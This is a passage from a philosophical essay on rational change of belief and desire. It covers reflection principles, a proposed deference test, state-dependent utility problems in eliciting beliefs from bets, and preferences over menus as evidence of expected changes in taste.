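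The usual Dutch book for conditionalisation assumes that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. This is reasonable if she has already decided, for example, what to believe if a test comes back positive. But someone who imagines being shown a proof of a claim that nearly all experts reject may have no plan except to think hard about it. She can't predict the result without doing the thinking, and neither can a bookmaker with no more computing power than she has. Demski concludes that she can then rationally move her credence almost anywhere, except up from 0.

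Her credence still must not move in a direction she can predict. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.6 to the claim that a large number is prime, but expects that after an hour's thought her credence will be 0.5 on average. She will pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the number is prime. She will also sell, for 50, a certificate that obliges her to pay, in an hour, 100 times her credence at that time. A bookmaker who makes both deals gains 10. If her credence after the hour is 0.3, she pays him 30 on the certificate, and he uses it to buy back the ticket, which she now values at 30. If her credence is 0.7, both sums are 70. He keeps the 10 whatever she concludes, and the argument holds even if she observes nothing during the hour.

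The argument assumes that she has opinions about what she will think later and is willing to bet on them. It shows only that her present credence must equal the average of the later credences she expects to have.

Demski adds that the agent must not change her mind back and forth for ever. If her credence keeps falling to 0.4 and rising to 0.6, a bookmaker can repeatedly buy a ticket from her at 40 and sell it back at 60. No finite number of reversals breaks this rule, so we cannot use it to criticise any particular change of mind.

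### Reflection for desire

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a parallel condition for desires. Desire Reflection requires that

V(A) = the expected value of later V(A)

so that how much an agent wants something now equals the average of how much she expects to want it later.

The condition allows foreseeable changes of taste, because it compares present and expected future valuations of the same outcome occurring on the same date. In an example from *No Regrets*, someone prefers the taste of bananas today and knows that tomorrow she will prefer oranges. She violates the condition only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

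A violation can cost the agent money. Suppose a customer has a standing order for orange juice. Today she would pay 10 cents to change the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. If she makes both changes, she spends 20 cents and gets the juice she would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that she could foresee this and refuse to make the first change, but he still finds her predicament worrying.

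He therefore relies on a weaker condition, which forbids only violations that come from conditionalising on new evidence. A friend who shares your original beliefs and your utilities might learn something he isn't allowed to tell you. If he may still advise you what to do, you should take his advice. Your better informed later self is in the same position as the friend, so the value you give each option now should be the value you expect her to give it.

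Jeffrey's desirabilities can violate even the weak condition. Arntzenius shows this with Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about a choice between boxes. He uses small sums, but the traditional ones make the effect easier to see. An opaque box contains either 1,000,000 or nothing, and another box contains 1,000. Mary may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. If we treat money as utility, Jeffrey's formula gives

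V(opaque box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Mary writes down her choice. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the opaque box, but by then she has forgotten what she wrote. Suppose she initially thinks she is equally likely to choose either option. Her credence that the box is full is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| | Value now | Value if she sees the million | Value if she sees an empty box | Average of later values |
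|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Both | 101,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |

She now prefers taking only the opaque box by a wide margin, but she is certain that she will later hope she chose both boxes. Her beliefs about the opaque box satisfy Reflection, since her credence that it is full is 0.5 and will become 1 or 0 with equal probability. The mismatch arises because, for an act A and something she might learn, E, Jeffrey's formula weights the value of "A and E" by P(E given A), while her expectation of the later value weights it by P(E). When A is taking only the opaque box and E is that it contains the million, these weights are 0.9 and 0.5.

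Arntzenius took this to count against Jeffrey's theory and in favour of causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it indicates. In causal decision theory, Mary weights the two possible contents by her unconditional credences, so today the opaque box is worth 500,000 and the two boxes together are worth 501,000. These values equal the averages she expects later.

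### The version that holds

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz replies that violating the condition can be rational, and he shows this without a predictor. In his example, Mary can pay 1 for a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning 1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.01 percent chance of winning the same prize without a ticket. Buying is worth 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × (−1) = 499 and not buying is worth 0.1, so she should buy.

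Later she learns whether she won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. In either case she hopes she didn't buy one, because 1,000 is better than 999 if she won, and 0 is better than −1 if she lost. She knew beforehand that she would hope this, and she was still right to buy a ticket.

A causal decision theorist could answer that these hopes concern only which news would be best. Someone who learns that she won can infer that she probably won because she bought a ticket, so buying still looks better by the causal formula. That would preserve Arntzenius's condition for causal values. But Schwarz's example still shows that an agent whose Jeffrey desirabilities violate the condition need not have made a mistake. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also disagrees with Arntzenius about how much foreseen regret matters.

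Schwarz proposes a condition closer to van Fraassen's original:

V(A given that later V(A) = x) = x

Mary satisfies it in both examples. If she supposes that she will later value not buying at 1,000, she is supposing that she will win, and winning without having bought a ticket is worth 1,000 to her now. In Newcomb's problem, if she supposes that she will later value the opaque box at 1,000,000, she is supposing that it is full, and taking a full box is worth 1,000,000 to her now. To recover her present valuation, she has to weight each later value by its probability given the act. For the opaque box, this gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000, which is her present valuation.

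Schwarz derives the condition from Reflection for belief and limits it to people who expect their desires to change in response to evidence, not because of "knocks on the head".

### The forest and the drug

We can use this condition to try to distinguish a better estimate from a changed preference. Suppose a donor values the survival of a distant forest he will never visit at 50, on a scale where 0 means that nothing changes and 100 means that his local hospital stays open. He has no new facts to look up, but he thinks that after a day of thought he is equally likely to value the forest's survival at 30 or 70. He could instead take a drug that will alter his feelings about nature based on a coin toss, leaving him at 70 for heads and 30 for tails.

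| | Valuation now | Possible later valuations | Average | Valuation now if told "70" | Valuation now if told "30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day's thought | 50 | 30 or 70 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| The drug | 50 | 30 or 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both changes satisfy Desire Reflection. The complication from Newcomb's problem does not arise, because the forest's survival has no bearing on what he will conclude or how the coin will land. His present valuation equals the average in both cases, so we cannot use the average to tell which change would be a correction.

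The last two columns can. Suppose a reliable source tells him today what he would conclude after a day's thought. If he hears "70", he has reason to value the forest at 70 immediately, because a day of weighing things he already knows and cares about would lead him there. If he hears instead that the drug would leave him at 70, he has learned only how a coin will land. He would still value the forest at 50, and might decide not to take the drug.

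We can call this the deference test. A change passes if the agent would adopt the later verdict now on learning what it will be. Any change that passes also satisfies the condition on averages, since 1/2 × 70 + 1/2 × 30 = 50, but the drug example shows that a change can satisfy that condition and still fail the test.

A bookmaker can exploit the same difference. If the donor expects to take the drug, he still values the forest at 50 on the supposition that he will end up valuing it at 70. The bets that cost the woman 10 would cost him 10 as well, if we measure his money on the same scale. The bets would not work if he expected to think instead, because on the supposition that his verdict will be 70, he would already refuse to sell for less than 70. By Briggs's account, his loss in the drug case shows only that he distrusts the drug, as he should. He would also have reason to keep his options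 open until he had finished thinking, but no reason to wait for the drug.

The test does not depend on whether the cause is chemical. If a pill only helped him concentrate, he could defer to the conclusion he would reach after taking it. But some changes that come from listening to arguments fail the test. The woman with the offer abroad ends up at 8 when her aunt speaks first. If she learned in advance that she would end up at 8, she would learn only that her aunt's train was on time, which is as uninformative as the coin.

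Deference can also be partial. The donor may suspect that half of any movement in his valuation would come from his mood that day. He would then move from 50 to 60 if told "70", and to 40 if told "30". His present valuation would still be the average, but he would treat the day's thought as a noisy measurement.

### Choosing for changing selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values people should use in a decision if they expect their values to change. He considers, but ultimately rejects, the view that a person's utilities are her best estimates of a single correct utility function. This view is similar to Broome's version of the desire-as-belief thesis.

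His example is Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that the objective value of an army career is 9 or 1, so she values enlisting at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. She knows that by thirty she will be 90 percent sure of one figure or the other, whether or not she enlists. She will then value enlisting at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She considers these equally likely, so her expected future valuation is 5, the same as her present one. She doesn't have to choose between her present and future values, because her present valuation already takes account of the later ones.

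Fernando is harder to fit into this view. His pension scheme offers to commit 10 percent of his pension irreversibly to effective charities. He wants to accept, but knows that by the time he retires he will want the money to go to his children. He can predict which way his valuation will move, so he violates Reflection. A defender of the view could say that the later shift will be irrational and that Fernando should ignore it, as he would ignore beliefs caused by magic mushrooms.

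That answer does not apply to Fernando's partner, Franklin. He now prefers health charities to educational ones but expects to prefer educational charities by the time he retires. He thinks both preferences and the future change between them are reasonable, but he sees no need to switch now. Pettigrew compares him with an analyst whose evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47. If she knows that she will drift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything, it doesn't follow that she should already be at 0.46.

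Franklin's change fails the deference test, but it is not a corruption. The test shows whether an agent treats a later valuation as better informed than his present one, but not whether he would be wrong to hold the later one. A changed preference can be legitimate, and the donor who starts to care about forests for their own sake need not have been mistaken before.

Pettigrew also separates the two claims that Reflection combines. The first is that a person's present credence should be the average of the credences she would have if she learned her later ones, which is a theorem of probability. The second is that she should adopt her later credence on learning what it is. Only the second claim is disputed, and how far she should defer to her later credence depends on how well it tracks the truth.

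He illustrates this with a case by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine are right and one is wrong, and who is wrong changes unpredictably. You conclude that a claim is true, with a credence of 0.9. Then you ask one of the others at random, who has concluded that it is false. Each of you is equally likely to be the one who is wrong, so your credence should drop to 0.5. You learn from the other person's conclusion without adopting it.

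Pettigrew's solution is to give weight to a person's past, present and future values. In his example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and the police, which would teach her to value conformity and would then suit her slightly better. She might give weight to those later values because they would be hers, without thinking them wiser than her present ones.

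This makes the test ambiguous. If the donor hears "70" and moves to 60, he may be discounting a noisy estimate, or he may be compromising with his later self. We can remove the ambiguity by supposing that he will never spend the day thinking, and that the source tells him what he would have concluded if he had. He then has no later self to compromise with, but the reported conclusion is as informative as before.

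### Limits of the test

An agent can learn from a verdict without copying it. Suppose the donor knows that long thought makes him gloomy and lowers all his conclusions of this kind by 10. He then expects to value the forest at 20 or 60, with an average of 40, and violates Desire Reflection. But if someone told him the verdict was 60, he would add back the 10 and move to 70. Because he knows about the bias and corrects for it, he gets as much from the day's thought as an unbiased reasoner would. The better question is therefore whether the verdict would change his valuation in a way he could justify, rather than whether he would accept the exact figure.

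A bias he doesn't know about is more serious. Briggs describes an example from Patrick Maher, who also argues against Reflection in *Diachronic Rationality*. You are 90 percent certain that a magician knows how a coin landed, and he is so eloquent that he could make you completely certain. You shouldn't defer to that certainty, since you know it would come from his eloquence. But people can be this persuasive with themselves, usually without noticing. If the donor spends the day building a case for whatever he felt like doing that morning, sincerely believing that he is weighing reasons, he will pass the deference test, because it measures how much he trusts his thinking and he may trust it too much.

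Comparing the figures also requires that a 70 tomorrow mean the same as a 70 today. Arntzenius notes that this may make no sense, because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. He therefore requires only that some permitted choice of scales satisfy Desire Reflection. On the donor's scale, the value of the hospital is constant. If we hold the value of the forest constant instead, the hospital is worth 100/50 = 2 forests today. After a day's thought, it will be worth either 100/30 = 3.33 or 100/70 = 1.43 forests, which average 2.38. Because this average differs from today's 2, the same expected changes violate Desire Reflection on this scale, although they satisfy it on the donor's.

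The deference test works better if we state the verdict as a preference. The source can tell the donor that he would be indifferent between saving the forest for certain and a 70 percent chance of saving the hospital. We can then ask whether, on hearing this, he would be indifferent between them today, without comparing the strength of his desires at two times. But we still can't tell whether he would have come to value the forest more or the hospital less. Arntzenius mentions the idea that complete possible worlds keep the same desirability at all times, which would settle the matter. However, this assumes that the donor's fundamental preferences do not change, and whether they change is what we were trying to find out.

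The remaining difficulty is that the agent has to judge the process by her present standards. Demski's version of the test for belief, which he calls strong self trust, is slightly too strong even for an ideal reasoner, and he notes that logical induction, a formal model of reasoning with limited computation, weakens it. He also holds that a rational agent trusts the results of what he calls a "virtuous epistemic process", not whatever she believes next, and would refuse a psychedelic pill that scrambled her beliefs. But two reasoners can each meet all his conditions and not trust each other at all. People also have no precise description of their own thinking, so they can't always tell whether some influence would continue or disrupt it.

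*The Desire Machine* shows that our verdict on a change of desire depends heavily on whether we judge it by the desires the person had before it or those she has afterwards. Almost every change looks bad by her earlier desires, because she will stop pursuing things she now wants. That standard implies that nobody should ever have given up their childhood ambitions. If we use her later desires instead, the best change would be an operation that made her want everything that actually happens. Requiring her desires to be coherent does not help much, since someone with no desires meets that requirement. The paper's solution is that some desires fit their objects better than others, which means abandoning the idea that a person's good depends only on what she wants.

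The deference test uses the earlier standpoint but is less conservative, because a person can recognise now that a later self would know better. Her present standards still determine which later selves count as knowing better. Before visiting the religious retreat, the woman would not adopt the verdict she would reach there, though she would endorse it afterwards. We can give priority to her earlier answer because she has to decide whether to go before she has been, but that does not make it better informed than the later one.

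## What choices can reveal about the cause of a change

The deference test depends on what a person would think on hearing a verdict, and only she can say what that is. Many economists would rather rely on what people do. An observer who sees the woman accept the offer abroad one day and decline it the next can't tell from the reversal alone whether her beliefs or her tastes changed. But he may see many more of her choices, including the bets she accepts, the insurance she buys and the options she pays to keep open.

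### Explaining change with stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, explained apparent changes of taste by changes in hidden prices. The hidden price of something a person ultimately wants is the goods and time she needs to produce a little more of it. Someone who listens to a lot of Mozart gets better at listening, so an hour of Mozart gives her more appreciation than before. The hidden price of appreciation has dropped, so she consumes more of it, although she cares about it no more than she used to.

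The hidden price of euphoria rises for the heroin addict. Suppose one dose used to produce one unit of euphoria and now produces half a unit, which doubles the price of each unit. If he cuts back from 10 units to 8, he needs 16 doses instead of 10. If he cuts back to 4 units, he needs only 8 doses, so his heroin use falls. The theory therefore explains his growing use only if his demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price.

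Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new desires. On Stigler and Becker's account, an advertiser persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that a product delivers more of something they already want. A buyer who comes to believe that a necklace confers prestige will pay more for it even if her desire for prestige has not changed.

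They offered stable tastes as a working assumption that economists should judge by its usefulness, and they granted that nobody could prove it directly. Their best argument for it is that an economist who may explain any puzzle by a change in tastes has little reason to look for a change in prices or incomes. This is a good reason to look for a hidden price first, but not to believe in one that nobody has found.

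The same behaviour usually fits a rival account. If each dose simply made the addict want heroin more, he would also take more of it over time and might also respond little to a rise in its price. To choose between the accounts, we would have to measure his euphoria, or his desire for it, separately from his purchases. Richard Bradley has objected that the changes of belief we must assume to keep tastes fixed can be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace.

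Evidence from outside a person's choices can sometimes help. Heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, we have an independent reason to expect it to alter some of them. We have no comparable evidence about the woman's evening of thought.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Bets seem to offer a way to separate belief from taste, provided the prize is worth as much to the bettor whatever the outcome. For example, if someone values a prize equally in rain and in dry weather, and would rather bet on rain than on dry weather to win it, she presumably thinks rain more likely.

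Suppose the country where the woman may spend her year uses crowns. A crown is worth one euro but may fall to a quarter of a euro. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays one euro if the crown holds its value and a ticket that pays one euro if it falls. At least two descriptions fit her indifference.

| | Credence that the crown holds | Credence that it falls | Utility of a euro if it holds | Utility of a euro if it falls | Expected utility of each ticket |
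|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Second description | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 25 | 5 |

On the second description, she is fairly confident in the crown, but a euro would be worth four times as much to her if the crown fell, because it would buy four times as many crowns. More bets of this kind would not help the observer tell the two descriptions apart. A contract that pays her x euros if the crown holds and y euros if it falls is worth 5x + 5y on both, as long as the sums are small enough for utility to be proportional to money.

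Tsakas (2023) states the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. We can replace her credence P(s) in each state s with any positive credence P′(s), as long as the new credences add up to 1 and we multiply her utilities in each state by P(s)/P′(s). In the example, a utility of 10 becomes 10 × 0.5/0.8 = 6.25 in one state and 10 × 0.5/0.2 = 25 in the other. Her choices stay the same because they depend only on the products of credence and utility, which the rule leaves unchanged.

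Savage's theorem rules this out only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state, because the probability function it assigns an agent is unique only under that assumption. His axioms don't guarantee the assumption. They require her to rank consequences the same way in every state, and she does so on both descriptions because she always prefers more euros to fewer.

The modeller also has to decide which consequences to treat as constant. If we assume that a euro has the same utility in both states, we get the first description. If we assume instead that a crown does, we get the second, in which a crown is worth 6.25 whether or not it falls against the euro. *State-Dependent Utilities* uses currencies to make the same point, and traces the problem to a case that Savage had discovered. According to Tsakas, Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was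 serious but he would live with it until something better came along.

The same ambiguity arises when someone changes their mind. Suppose that after an evening's thought, the woman values the first ticket at 8 and the second at 2. Her credence that the crown will hold may have risen from 0.5 to 0.8, with a euro still worth 10 to her whether it holds or falls. Or her credence may have stayed at 0.5, while the utility of a euro rose to 16 if the crown holds and dropped to 4 if it falls. She would make the same choices between the contracts in both cases.

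The error can be large. In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would leave her 90,000 better off if he doesn't recover and 10,000 worse off if he does. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9. But she may value money more if they can enjoy it together. If his recovery would make money worth three times as much to her, the same indifference implies a credence of only 0.75.

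In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes a more extreme case. An expert on a country's politics believes a certain candidate will win the election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter to her. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would be badly misled, because betting on the likely winner would gain her nothing she cared about.

### What can restore the distinction

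Sometimes a person's bets reveal that the value they place on money depends on which state of the world obtains. In another of Baccelli's examples, Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. If she lives, his utility for money will be proportional to the amount. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and his utility will be the square root of the amount. We can offer him a bet on her death, or a bet on an event that can happen only if she lives and to which he gives a credence of 0.1.

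| Prize | Bet on her death | Bet on the other event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| 9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |

An observer who ignored the change in Mr Smith's utilities would conclude from his choice with the large prize that he thinks the other event more likely than his wife's death, and from his choice with the small prize that he thinks it less likely. The observer would notice the problem because these conclusions contradict each other. The woman's bets on the crown lead to no such contradiction, because her utility for euros is proportional to the amount in both states and only the rate differs.

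One remedy is to ask about hypothetical choices. Suppose we ask the woman how she would value the two tickets if she knew that the crown had an even chance of falling. If she says she would value the second four times as much as the first, then a euro is worth four times as much to her if the crown falls. Her actual indifference then implies that her credence in a fall is a quarter of her credence that the crown will hold, so the second description is right. But her answer is about a situation she isn't in, and nobody observed her choosing anything. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must likewise rely on preferences that extend beyond choices.

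Tsakas tries to do better by having the agent bet on a proxy, a second question that bears on the first but in which she has no further stake. Suppose the paralysed man is in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that half the patients receive the drug and half a placebo, but not which he received. If he recovers, she won't care which it was, so a bet on the drug that counts only if he recovers reveals her credence that he received the drug, given his recovery. A similar bet that counts only if he stays paralysed reveals her credence given that outcome.

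Say these credences are 0.6 and 0.35. If r is her credence that he will recover, their weighted average must equal the 0.5 she gave the drug at the start:

0.6 · r + 0.35 · (1 − r) = 0.5

so r = 0.6. From this we can work out that her credence in his recovery given the placebo is 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.48, which is what she would believe if there were no trial. At no point did we compare the value of money if he recovers with its value if he doesn't.

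An observer could repeat the procedure after she had spent an evening thinking about her husband's condition, and see whether her belief had changed. He would still have to assume that she doesn't care about the drug once she knows the outcome, which would be false if it had serious side effects. That is easier to defend than the assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, but it is still an assumption about her values that the observer has to supply.

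### What a ranking of propositions leaves open

Jeffrey's theory avoids hypothetical gambles altogether, and as a result it determines beliefs and desires less precisely. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out a theorem by Ethan Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms. If credences P and desirabilities V fit someone's ranking of propositions, then so do

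P′(A) = P(A) · (c · V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a · V(A) + b) / (c · V(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions, where T is the empty news that is certain to be true:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order.
- c · V(T) + d = 1, which makes the new credences add up to 1.
- c · V(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, which keeps the new credences positive.

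When c is 0, only the zero and unit of desirability change, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Otherwise, the credences change too.

Let A be the proposition that the town abroad is friendly. Suppose the woman's credence in A is 0.5, and that A has a desirability of 1 and its negation −1, so V(T), the desirability of the empty news, is 0. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Then ad − bc = 1 and c · V(T) + d = 1, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds if every proposition in her ranking has a desirability above −2.

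| | P | V | c · V + d | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly town | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Unfriendly town | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Empty news | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new numbers obey Jeffrey's formula, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0. They also keep the three propositions, and all others in her ranking, in the same order. So if the observer knows only how she ranks propositions, he can't tell whether her credence in a friendly town is 0.5 or 0.75. If he described her with the first pair of functions in the morning and the second in the evening, he would report that both her beliefs and her desires had changed, even though her ranking had not.

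Her ranking does reveal some of her credences. If she is indifferent between a proposition (say, that a coin lands heads) and the empty news, the proposition's desirability is 0 on this scale. The multiplier c · V + d is then 1, so every permitted transformation leaves her credence in it unchanged. Tsakas's proxy relies on a similar fact, that it is easiest to measure a person's beliefs about matters in which she has no stake.

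Her ranking would reveal all her credences if there were no limit to how good or bad propositions could be for her, because any value of c other than 0 would then violate the third condition for some proposition. But Broome finds it unclear what features someone's preferences would need for there to be no such limit, which makes it hard for an observer to check.

Hypothetical gambles would also distinguish the two pairs of functions. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the town is friendly. With the first pair, the gamble is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, so the woman should be indifferent between it and the empty news. With the second pair, it is worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × (−2) = −2/3, so she should prefer the empty news. But a coin cannot make a town friendly, so to state a preference she would have to set aside what she believes about how towns work. Jeffrey thought the main advantage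 of his theory was that it never requires this.

### Paying to keep options open

The choices a person makes before a change can show what she expects from it. The economist David Kreps began the formal study of such choices in 1979. He considered preferences between menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. His central condition was that adding an option to a menu never makes it worse. Someone who isn't sure what she will want has a reason to prefer the larger menu, and Kreps called this a preference for flexibility.

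The donor from the forest example will now give his money either to the forest or to a library, and he values each at 50. He expects that after a day's thought he will value the forest at 70 or 30 with equal probability. If he trusts his thinking, he will give to the forest in the first case and to the library in the second, so having both options is worth 1/2 × 70 + 1/2 × 50 = 60 to him. Committing today to either one is worth only 50, so he should pay up to 10 to keep his options open, as we would expect from Good's theorem on free information.

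If he expects to take the drug instead, he will learn nothing about the forest from his later valuation of it. He will give to the forest if the drug makes him value it at 70 and to the library if the drug makes him value the forest at 30, but by his present standards both gifts are worth 50, so he has no reason to pay for flexibility. He would have a reason to pay for commitment only if the two options differed in value today. The next table shows what happens when we change the value of the library.

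| Value of the library | Best commitment today | Keep both options, then think | Keep both options, then take the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | forest: 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | either: 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | library: 60 | 65 | 55 |

When the library is worth 40, the donor would pay up to 5 to keep the option of giving to the forest if he expects to think, and up to 5 to remove it if he expects the drug. An observer could learn something from these payments that the final gift would not show, but only by observing them before the donor thinks or takes the drug. Afterwards, a donor who valued the forest at 70 would be equally glad that he could still give to it, whether he had reached that value through thinking or the drug.

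The payments could also measure partial trust, but only if the observer knows what each donor expects to conclude. Suppose the donor would take a later valuation of 70 as a reason to value the forest at only 60 now, and the library is worth 50. Keeping both options is then worth 1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 50 = 55, so he will pay up to 5 to keep them. But a donor who trusts his thinking completely and expects to end up valuing the forest at 60 or 40 would also pay up to 5.

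### The cost of contemplation

So far the donor's thinking has been free. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, study a person who can find out more about her tastes before she chooses from a menu, but finds it tiring or unpleasant to do so. The value of a menu M to her is

V(M) = max over G of { E[ max over x in M of E(U(x) given G) ] − c(G) }

where G is a way of thinking about the options and c(G) is its cost. We can read the formula from the inside out. For each conclusion she might reach by thinking in way G, she works out the expected utility of every option and picks the best. She then averages over the possible conclusions, subtracts the cost, and chooses the way of thinking for which the result is highest.

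The donor can choose without thinking, which is worth 50, or spend the day thinking, which is worth 60 minus whatever he loses by spending the day that way. If he loses 6, the menu is worth 54. If he would lose more than 10, he won't think and the menu is worth 50.

The effort of thinking affects his other choices as well. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether he chooses between the forest and the library or the money goes to the hospital. If he has to state his choice before the toss, a day's thought gives him an expected benefit of 1/2 × 10 = 5. The effort outweighs this at 6, so he doesn't think. If he can wait for the toss, he will think only if his choice matters, for an expected gain of 1/2 × (10 − 6) = 2. He therefore prefers to see the coin land first. If thinking took no effort, he would gain 5 in either case and would not mind when he had to choose. Ergin and Sarver call this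 preference for waiting an aversion to contingent planning. Their example is a diner who would rather know whether she is going to a seafood or a steak restaurant before she decides what to order.

In their model, contemplation may greatly change how much someone wants an option but leaves her average valuation unchanged, much as Desire Reflection requires. If a person's choices between menus fit the model, we can describe her as if she were discovering tastes she already had. We still can't say how likely each discovery is, because the problem of state-dependent utility arises here too.

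Ergin and Sarver show this with a numerical example, which we can apply to two diners choosing among fish, steak and pasta. Thinking takes the same effort for both diners.

| | Chance of this conclusion | Utility of fish | Utility of steak | Utility of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner | 1/3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| | 2/3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second diner | 2/3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| | 1/3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

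The first diner has a one-in-three chance of discovering a strong desire for fish, while the second has a two-in-three chance of discovering a mild one. Before the cost of thinking, a menu of fish and steak is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1 to the first diner and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1 to the second. They also agree on the value of every other menu, because multiplying the chance of each conclusion by its utilities gives the same products for both. Ergin and Sarver can identify these products from choices between menus, but not the chances and utilities separately.

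We could distinguish the diners by watching what they order. Over many evenings with fish and steak on the menu, the first will order fish about a third of the time and the second about two thirds. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove that someone's choices between menus and her later choices from them can together determine the chances and the utilities, although neither is enough by itself. The method needs a record of repeated choices, but the woman will decide about her year abroad only once.

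### Where the test fails

Dean and McNeill (2014), in a paper also called *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Ahn and Sarver's model by having people choose between menus of work contracts and then decide how much effort to make under them. They found that 48 percent of participants strictly preferred flexibility, and that the model described the link between the two kinds of choice well. But people may want flexibility because they don't know how tired they will be, rather than because they expect further thought to change their minds.

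More generally, paying to keep options open doesn't prove that someone trusts her later judgement. A diner may want to keep her options open because she knows her appetite varies from day to day for no particular reason, even though she has nothing to learn about which dish is better. Likewise, someone who gives weight to her later values merely because they will be hers, like Pettigrew's Aneri, could pay for flexibility even if she expected her values to change at random.

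Paying to commit is also ambiguous. It may show that someone expects a change she doesn't endorse, as with the donor and the drug. Ergin and Sarver mention two other reasons, regret and temptation. A person who wants to avoid regret may prefer a short menu because it leaves her fewer rejected options to wonder about. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied temptation in 2001. A dieter may ask for a menu without desserts because she expects to give in. She may also ask for it when she is sure she would refuse dessert but would find refusing unpleasant, and then she expects no change in what she chooses.

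*The price of flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2013) adds the cost of thinking. Its agent values a menu by its content, minus a thinking cost that depends on the menu. Suppose the donor trusts his thinking completely but knows that he will agonise over two options, at a cost of 12. Keeping both is then worth 60 − 12 = 48, and he would pay up to 2 to commit himself to one. An observer might wrongly infer that he expects his thinking to corrupt him.

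In Ergin and Sarver's model this cannot happen, because the donor could ignore one of the options, skip the thinking and still get 50. The two models therefore differ on whether people can choose not to think about an option in front of them. Some people probably can and others can't, so an observer would have to find out which kind of person the donor was before interpreting his payment for commitment. The observer could offer to have someone else choose for him from the full menu after he had thought it over and reported his conclusion, but the donor would still have to agonise over the choice. A better check would be to make thinking easier, for example by giving him more time. If he then stopped paying to commit, he had probably been paying to avoid the effort of thinking.

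These payments depend on people's expectations, which can be wrong. A donor who will only rationalise his first impulse, but doesn't know it, will pay to keep his options open, just as he would pass the deference test. If the woman doesn't foresee that her evening of thought will change her mind, she won't pay for flexibility or for commitment. Ahn and Sarver's method can detect a failure of foresight when someone later chooses options she had seen no value in keeping. The observer would then know that she hadn't expected to want them, but not whether she had failed to foresee a discovery or a new taste.

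## Whether utility can be a real number for an agent with limited computation

In the examples so far, each person has an exact number for every option at every moment, such as 4 for going abroad or 50 for the forest. Someone halfway through a long calculation may have no such number. Whether that matters depends on what a utility is.

An agent's utility could be an exact value that follows from what she knows and cares about, even if she hasn't worked it out. When the woman guessed that a sociable year abroad was worth 10, its parts already added up to 8, so in this sense its utility was 8 all along. Utility could also be her current estimate, which was 10 before she did the sum and 8 afterwards. Or it could be a summary of her preferences that corresponds to nothing in her mind. If her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function fits them, and an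 observer can use it to describe her even if she never thinks in numbers. According to the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), it would make no sense to ask her what that function is.

If she hasn't finished computing, she may fail to satisfy two axioms in particular, completeness and continuity, because they require comparisons she may never finish. Completeness requires her to rank going abroad as better than, worse than or equal to staying, and halfway through the computation she may be unable to. Continuity requires some lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam to be exactly as good as Bangkok, and to find that lottery she would have to recognise a tie. Transitivity and independence are less of a problem because they mostly constrain comparisons she has already made.

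### Computable real numbers

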